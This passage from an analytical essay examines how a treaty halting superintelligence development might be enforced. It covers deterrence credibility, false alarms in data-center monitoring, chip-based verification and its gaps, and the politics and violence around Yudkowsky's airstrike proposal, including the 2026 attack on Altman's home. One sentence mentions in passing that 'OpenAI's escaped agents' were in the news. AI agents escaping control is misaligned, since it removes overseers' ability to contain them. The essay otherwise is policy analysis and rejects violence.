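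Governments may also doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading Cold War theorist of deterrence, argued that a threat becomes believable when the side making it can no longer easily back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but its soldiers would have died in one, and a president would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war. A coalition could make it harder to back down by publishing the exact act that would trigger a strike and by requiring its members to respond, though the draft treaty contains no such requirement.

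There are reasons to think f would not be zero even against a nuclear power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that rivals of the United States might risk nuclear war to keep it from acquiring AI that threatened their sovereignty. Coalition members who feared extinction would have at least as strong a motive. But the target can also make threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. The paper would keep the detailed policy largely secret and the public version deliberately vaguer, nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's approach. If a holdout with nuclear weapons made similar commitments with harsher penalties, the coalition would have more reason to hesitate.

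The coalition could make up for some of this doubt with milder penalties that it is sure to impose. The hesitant coalition in the table, with d at 0.8 and f at 0.5, could deter the project by raising f above 0.625. It could also leave f unchanged and sanction every violator it detected, provided the sanctions caused the government a loss of just over a quarter of G. Most governments would find the threat of sanctions much more credible than the threat of force, at least if they depended on trade with the coalition.

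Schelling also pointed out that a threat needs a promise to go with it. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person who stops expects not to be shot. A government that suspected the coalition of looking for a pretext, for example to cripple a competitor or overthrow a regime, would see less benefit in obeying. If X is the loss it expects even if it obeys, the condition becomes:

d·f > (G + X)/(G + C)

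If G and C are equal and X is a fifth as large, d·f has to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the firm coalition, at 0.56, no longer deters cheating. X also includes the fear that another state will cheat and get ahead. A single strike on flimsy evidence could therefore weaken the halt even if it frightened every government, because governments would have less to lose by cheating.

### Most alarms would be false

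Suppose the coalition monitors 1,000 data centers, one of which is violating the halt. Its methods detect 90 percent of violators and wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent sites. On average, it will get 0.9 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms will be real. The share is this low, even though the methods are quite accurate, because almost all the sites are innocent.

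A coalition that bombed after a single alarm would therefore hit about eleven innocent sites for every guilty one. Even someone nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone should object to this. In the earlier near-certain case, a strike had an expected benefit of 0.475 and an expected harm of 0.06, on a scale where extinction is 1. If only 8 percent of alarms are real, the benefit falls to about 0.04, less than the harm.

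This is why inspection has to come before force. If a second check had the same error rates and also came back positive, the chance that the site was guilty would rise from 8 to 89 percent. This assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. Two ways of measuring heat from a satellite would not meet that condition, because an innocent building with unusually powerful cooling could trigger both. An inspector who examines the chips and their records has a different kind of evidence. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway unnoticed by air-traffic control.

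A government's refusal to admit inspectors is also weak evidence of guilt. If guilty governments refuse nine times out of ten and innocent ones three times out of ten, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 8 to 21 percent. The coalition would need stronger evidence before it bombed a non-party, such as intercepted orders or a defector from the project.

Debs and Monteiro also considered what happens when a state can arm in secret. The state may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming at all. Together, the two results suggest that threats of force would make a halt more stable while forbidden projects are easy to see, but dangerous once they are easy to hide.

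False alarms also limit how far the coalition should follow Schelling's advice. A promise to bomb after every alarm would be highly credible, but most of the data centers the coalition destroyed would have broken no rules. The coalition would do better to commit firmly to demanding an inspection after every alarm, and to use force only against violations confirmed by inspectors or equally strong evidence.

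### Lessons from arms-control verification

Governments have often failed to agree on inspections even when both sides wanted a treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on banning all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty and spying each government would tolerate, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

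Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which solving one problem may make another worse. Inspectors who check whether a training run is legal may also learn how fast a country can assemble its chips, which sites do military work and how a company trains its models. The inspected country restricts access to protect these secrets. That leaves more uncertainty, so the other side's politicians demand more access. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can detect cheating in a small amount of data can also find secrets in it.

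A threat of force would probably make this dispute worse, because the inspected country would fear attack as well as spying. Daley's example is easier than a halt, since the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. He thinks even this would appeal mainly to countries that did not expect a small lead to become permanent.

He proposes designing the monitoring to reveal whether a run is legal and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors keep. Governments could also test the methods together before negotiations begin. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Meanwhile, opponents of that treaty argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real but hard to carry out, and people could cite it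 as either a fatal loophole or a minor one, as they could with any hidden-cluster scenario.

Timing matters more for AI. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." In the deterrence model, that is a case of G without C, however quickly bombers follow. He recommends continuous monitoring during training, rapid challenges and gradually increasing penalties, starting with closer inspection or the loss of market access.

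Recent technical work suggests that auditors could account for most computing power but not all of it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what every chip is doing, and think robust audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Even so, 6 percent of Colossus 2's capacity is about 67,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10^25 FLOP in under two days at half their peak speed.

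NIPP, an American defense think tank, raises the more basic objection that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, energy and talent. This is a good reason not to expect a treaty to count AI models as if they were missiles. The objection is weaker against a halt that counts chips, since chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them.

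### Smaller training runs

Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable AI with less computing power. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes that shared a training method to find how much capability comes from computing power alone, and used the result to estimate how much of the progress at the frontier came from better methods.

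At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^25 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, two years later. The estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. The times below again assume that chips run at half their peak speed.

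| Yearly fall in computing needs | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 116 days | 20 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 13 days | 2.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3 days | 201 days |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^21 | 67 minutes | 3 days |

A site with 1,000 chips can be mistaken for a hospital or a hotel. If a run there takes 116 days, the coalition has some chance of hearing about it from an informant and sending inspectors, but a three-day run will probably be over before the host government answers the coalition's first letter. In the deterrence model, d falls every year unless the coalition keeps lowering its limits and watching smaller sites. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP now would fall below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP per run in about 15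 months.

The real decline in d may be slower. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. He gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10^20 FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient. A small secret site would then gain less from this progress. A halt could also ban research into more efficient training, although such research takes fewer chips than training a frontier model and would be harder to detect.

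Anthropic has since provided evidence that frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Someone replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more.

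This matters most for proposals with high thresholds. A ban that began at 10^27 FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The draft treaty's limit is much lower, at 10^24 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had also recommended a lower threshold for ordinary regulation since June, with rules for large developers starting at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

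Governments could limit something other than computing power. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would agree not to pass a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan likes the measure for research but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be of little use against a holdout, because analysts can count cooling towers in satellite images but can't measure loss that way.

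### Deterrence compared with an open race

Threats of force may be dangerous but still safer than the alternative. Barnett and Scher used their own judgment to rate four possible futures, including one they call "Threat of Sabotage," in which countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to attack it. This scenario resembles mutual assured AI malfunction and doesn't require an agreement to halt.

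| Scenario | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | High |
| American national project to build advanced AI first | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | Medium |

They think the stability of Threat of Sabotage depends on how much countries can see of one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them and how long a breakout would take. Countries could improve all three. They could allow inspection flights, as the Treaty on Open Skies did, or dismantle data centers, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI systems could already do AI research, countries might have to delete them and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify. The arrangement would start to look like a halt if countries made enough of these changes.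 Otherwise, it might gradually fail, because each side would learn to block the other's methods of sabotage.

That last possibility also worries Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If AI became good at finding and fixing security flaws, a well-funded project might be almost immune to hacking, and missiles would be the only threat left. A country might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful model there, perhaps after the rival had begun hiding its work. They also cite a saying from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Deterrence works only if every important government knows about the threat and takes it seriously.

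But an open race could lead to nuclear war too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to help armed forces find enemy missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Autonomous weapons could start fights that nobody intended, and leaders would have less time to decide. A country that was losing the race might attack before its rival finished. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They still think deterrence deserves study, mainly because it could give safety researchers more time. But they expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centers unnecessary.

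Neither comparison quite fits Yudkowsky's proposal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of great-power war under a halt as low, but they assume that the major powers cooperate, while his plan would also threaten any country that refused. If the only holdout were a small state without nuclear weapons, that risk would probably stay close to low. If Russia or China stayed out, the coalition and the holdout would threaten each other much as rivals do in Threat of Sabotage, where Barnett and Scher rate the risk as high.

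## What the talk of airstrikes did to the campaign for a halt

A halt would require governments to sign an agreement and voters to accept it. When TIME published Yudkowsky's article in March 2023, people who shared his fear of AI disagreed about whether the passage on airstrikes would increase or reduce support for a halt.

The commenter who had posted extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum expected the movement to lose credibility. This commenter thought it would become much harder to work with people who took the danger seriously but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another predicted that everyone worried about AI would be seen as a Luddite and a fearmonger, especially if years passed without a disaster. Others on the forum thought extreme talk would help the cause by drawing attention to it and making its moderate wing look reasonable, or by widening the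 Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without ridicule.

Yudkowsky had no such strategy in mind. In an interview the day after the article came out, he said he had assumed that stopping AI had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the tech industry often thought maybe nobody should build it. He said it then seemed foolish not even to try to say what ought to be done.

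### Readers and experiments

In the earliest, informal test, a commenter on the forum sent the article to four friends who had no connection with AI or effective altruism. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favored slowing AI drastically because experts took the danger seriously. Another wanted safeguards but called the article overwrought and thought its argument had gaps. The commenter reported that the friends were open to the article's ideas.

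This is only weak evidence against the first prediction, because people answering a friend tend to be thoughtful and polite, and four is a tiny sample. Even if the article repelled one reader in four, four readers picked at random would have a 32 percent chance (0.75^4) of including none of them.

Experiments on "radical flanks," the extreme wings of social movements, bear on the second prediction. For *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. The moderate group seemed less radical by contrast, so participants identified with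 it more.

In experiments by Simpson and his colleagues, radical tactics such as violence or destroying property made moderates look better, but a radical agenda alone did not. People still sometimes cite this work in defense of extreme demands. Yudkowsky's agenda was radical, but his tactic was a magazine opinion piece, so the experiments give little reason to think that the article made moderates look better. Readers may treat a demand for airstrikes like a violent tactic because its content is so violent, but the experiments did not test that.

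### Public opinion and politics since 2023

Concern about AI has grown. In December 2022, 38 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and by August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column from April 2026, cites a survey in which most voters expected superintelligence to be mostly harmful and AI was gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue.

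These numbers would be surprising if the article had discredited concern about AI. They don't show that it helped, because the rise has many other causes. Between the two Pew surveys, millions of people first tried ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. By October 2026, people had also read about OpenAI's escaped agents and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and many feared for their jobs. Nobody can separate the effect of one article from all of this. To measure the effect of the airstrike sentence, a researcher would have to randomly assign half of a sample to read the article with the sentence and half to read it without, then ask everyone about a halt.

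None of these survey questions was about force, either. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only stricter testing, and might not accept an airstrike, let alone a risk of nuclear war.

The behavior of prominent people is better evidence against the first prediction. About two months after the article, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They probably would not have signed if Yudkowsky had made the subject disreputable. But they endorsed his concern, not his remedy, and their companies kept training larger models.

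The campaign itself also grew. The protest group PauseAI started in the Netherlands in May 2023 and now has chapters around the world, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). It took its name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, and the institute is its largest single funder. So the best-known grassroots group to appear that spring grew out of the moderate proposal. The article may have made the letter look reasonable, but the evidence fits equally well with the letter having succeeded by itself.

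Some politicians still listen to Yudkowsky. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers. He answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country. The sponsors later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his answer may have contributed to that. The only evidence for his influence is his own account, but it suggests that the TIME article did not make all politicians shun him.

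Attacks on data centers have meanwhile become an ordinary subject for national security writers. Hendrycks and colleagues put them on an escalation ladder in 2025, and Stokes discussed them for CNAS in 2026. These writers started from the rivalry between the United States and China and probably would have reached the subject without Yudkowsky, though someone who hoped in 2023 that his article would widen debate could point to their work. The idea of strikes became more respectable, but not the worldwide halt that he wanted them to protect.

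### "Bombing data centers" as an opponent's phrase

Opponents began to shorten Yudkowsky's sentence almost immediately. Solana's headline of April 4, 2023 reduced it to "Bomb the Data Centers." That June, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attributed Yudkowsky's demand to a whole movement, describing AI's critics as wanting restrictions that ranged from a ban on development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war."

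By April 2026, some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were quoting Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them, he complains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He used neither phrase in his TIME article. When he objected, they told him that he had pretty much said it. He replies that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important. He adds that TIME gave him one day to write the article, and that he thought he had worded the part they misquote carefully.

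"Nuking" is false, since he asked for an airstrike and said two days later that conventional weapons would do. "Bombing" is more defensible, because destroying a building with a missile is bombing it in the ordinary sense. But the short version leaves out the treaty, the governments and the word "rogue," so a listener could easily picture a private attack, such as a truck bombing.

The accusation became more serious after someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on April 10, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported on April 14 that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. The next day Goldman quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Weiss-Blatt named Yudkowsky and argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young,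 anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence.

By late 2026, the phrase could also refer to American military planning. A headline about Stokes's August 27 report began "Bomb Chinese data centers." Stokes had recommended only a study and had no interest in a worldwide halt.

The phrase has lasted more than three years, so it evidently serves opponents well. There is hardly any evidence on whether it changes anyone's mind about a halt. It may mostly circulate among people who had already made up their minds.

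### How campaigners now speak of enforcement

MIRI still explicitly includes military force in its proposals, most fully in its draft treaty. Other groups generally call for a ban, a treaty or a slowdown and leave out military action. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, but does not specify what should happen to a country that refuses. Miotti's proposal for ControlAI also does not call for force.

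PauseAI relies on petitions, public education and lawful protest. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organization, told Goldman that she wanted "democratic change through democratic means." Elmore vets volunteers and tightly controls the group's messages so that nobody associates it with extreme views. She expelled two members who wanted to commit civil disobedience. They then founded a rival group, Stop AI, which protests outside the headquarters of AI companies and says it is committed to nonviolence.

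Leaving force out makes it easier to recruit people who would accept a treaty but not a war. But Yudkowsky has warned that opponents can then supply the missing details themselves, and journalists can still ask PauseAI what it would do about a holdout. Yudkowsky did spell out the use of force, and critics still made things up about him. MIRI and the quieter groups have campaigned at the same time and to the same public, so the polls cannot show which approach persuades more people.

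### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Solana ended his 2023 attack on the TIME article by warning that it would get someone killed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. Daniel Eth replied that this prediction was overconfident and that such fears should not constrain a serious debate. He added that leftist talk presumably makes rich people somewhat less safe, but that this is not a good argument for silencing leftists.

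The April 2026 attack is the closest thing to a test of these warnings. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) sets out the FBI's allegations. At about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m., he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document.

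The document had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning," he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere." The second part was about "our impending extinction." The third was a letter to Altman, which said that if Altman survived, he would take it as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

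Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant had meant to change public policy. *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (San Francisco District Attorney, 2026) announced additional state felony charges. On May 5, the defendant pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026).

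His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be," as Courthouse News reported. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on July 8 that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which usually means treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyer was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The July hearing did not decide his guilt, and the law presumes him innocent.

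### How the campaign responded

Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day. PauseAI wished Altman and his family safety and peace, and said the attacker had never been one of its activists. The attacker had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes one from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied by threatening to ban him if he called for violence.

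PauseAI also argued that without peaceful outlets, frightened people are more likely to act alone. One of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman much the same. The argument seems sensible, but this case gives it only mixed support, because Moreno-Gama had found both groups. On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting. The rule kept the forum peaceful, but if the charges are true, it did not prevent him from acting violently.

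Yudkowsky replied on April 13 with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He rejected violence by individuals mainly because he thought it could not work. If an executive shut down a laboratory, the owners would find another executive or the researchers would move to another company, and Nvidia would sell its chips to someone else. He wrote that desperation does not make violence effective, just as "killing puppies" does not cure a child's cancer. He also thought the attack had hurt the cause, and he accused some accelerationists of trying to goad its supporters into violence because they knew violence would hurt it.

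One reader of the essay thought its comparison with puppies would not persuade the people who most needed persuading, because Altman, unlike a puppy, does help to drive the race, and an attacker might believe that removing him would gain time. Another wrote that people should "neither expect nor hope" that sane individuals will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. This is the inference Solana had warned about and the essay was written to prevent. Yudkowsky argued from effectiveness because he thought this would persuade even people unmoved by morality, but someone who disagrees about effectiveness is left with less reason to hold back.

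Yudkowsky is probably right about the effectiveness of violence. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones do not, but only 40 percent confident that violence backfires. A critic objected that academics may be unwilling to publish a finding that violence works. There was no sign that the attack had ended discussion of AI controls in Washington. The Future of Life Institute noted that, within a week, President Trump said in a television interview that there should be a "kill switch" for AI.

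### Influence and cause

In late January 2026, more than two months before the attack, Moreno-Gama told Longview Investigations that what really got him into the subject was "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy." Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Leahy is another prominent campaigner against superintelligence. This is strong evidence that arguments about the risk of extinction shaped his views, because he said so himself before he faced any charges.

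The evidence that the talk of airstrikes influenced him is much weaker. The passages in Villalobos's affidavit do not mention airstrikes, a treaty or any author who inspired him, though an affidavit of this kind includes only what a judge needs to approve an arrest. One of his online essays, "A Eulogy for Man," excerpted in The Decoder, compares AI to a more advanced civilization that conquers a weaker one, and praises the warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas. It blames "a few insecure men at the top," whereas Yudkowsky argued that no individual matters enough for an attack to help.

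Moreno-Gama's remark about proving himself "fully sincere" recalls Solana's argument in 2023 that a true believer would turn to force. Moreno-Gama apparently accepted a similar test. Nothing suggests that he got it from Solana, but a person could find this reasoning from belief to violence among the movement's critics as well as its members.

Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile in The New Yorker, published days earlier. He had called the profile "incendiary," a word he later took back. It may have affected the timing, but the "close to midnight" message was already four months old. Altman also asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric." Platformer replied that AI executives had done much of the escalating. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," so a frightened young man could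 have learned from OpenAI's own chief executive to expect extinction.

A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "no data centers." That attack looks more like the result of a local dispute than of fear of superintelligence. But in November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. The Kirchner incident and the firebombing happened within five months of each other, and both involved people who had passed through groups opposed to advanced AI, which makes Weiss-Blatt's concern reasonable.

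They do not show that the rhetoric made violence more common. Suppose that 10 million people believe AI may cause extinction, and that one adult in 5 million attacks somebody each year in the name of some cause. Two of the believers would then attack somebody each year even if the belief made them no more likely to be violent and only affected whom they attacked. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

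Weiss-Blatt's charge is also broader than the one critics made in 2023. If talk of imminent extinction can push a vulnerable person toward violence, the TIME article would have been dangerous even without its sentence about airstrikes, and so would the warning that Altman signed two months later. To connect the attack to the talk of airstrikes in particular, investigators would need evidence such as a message in which Moreno-Gama cited it as a reason to act.
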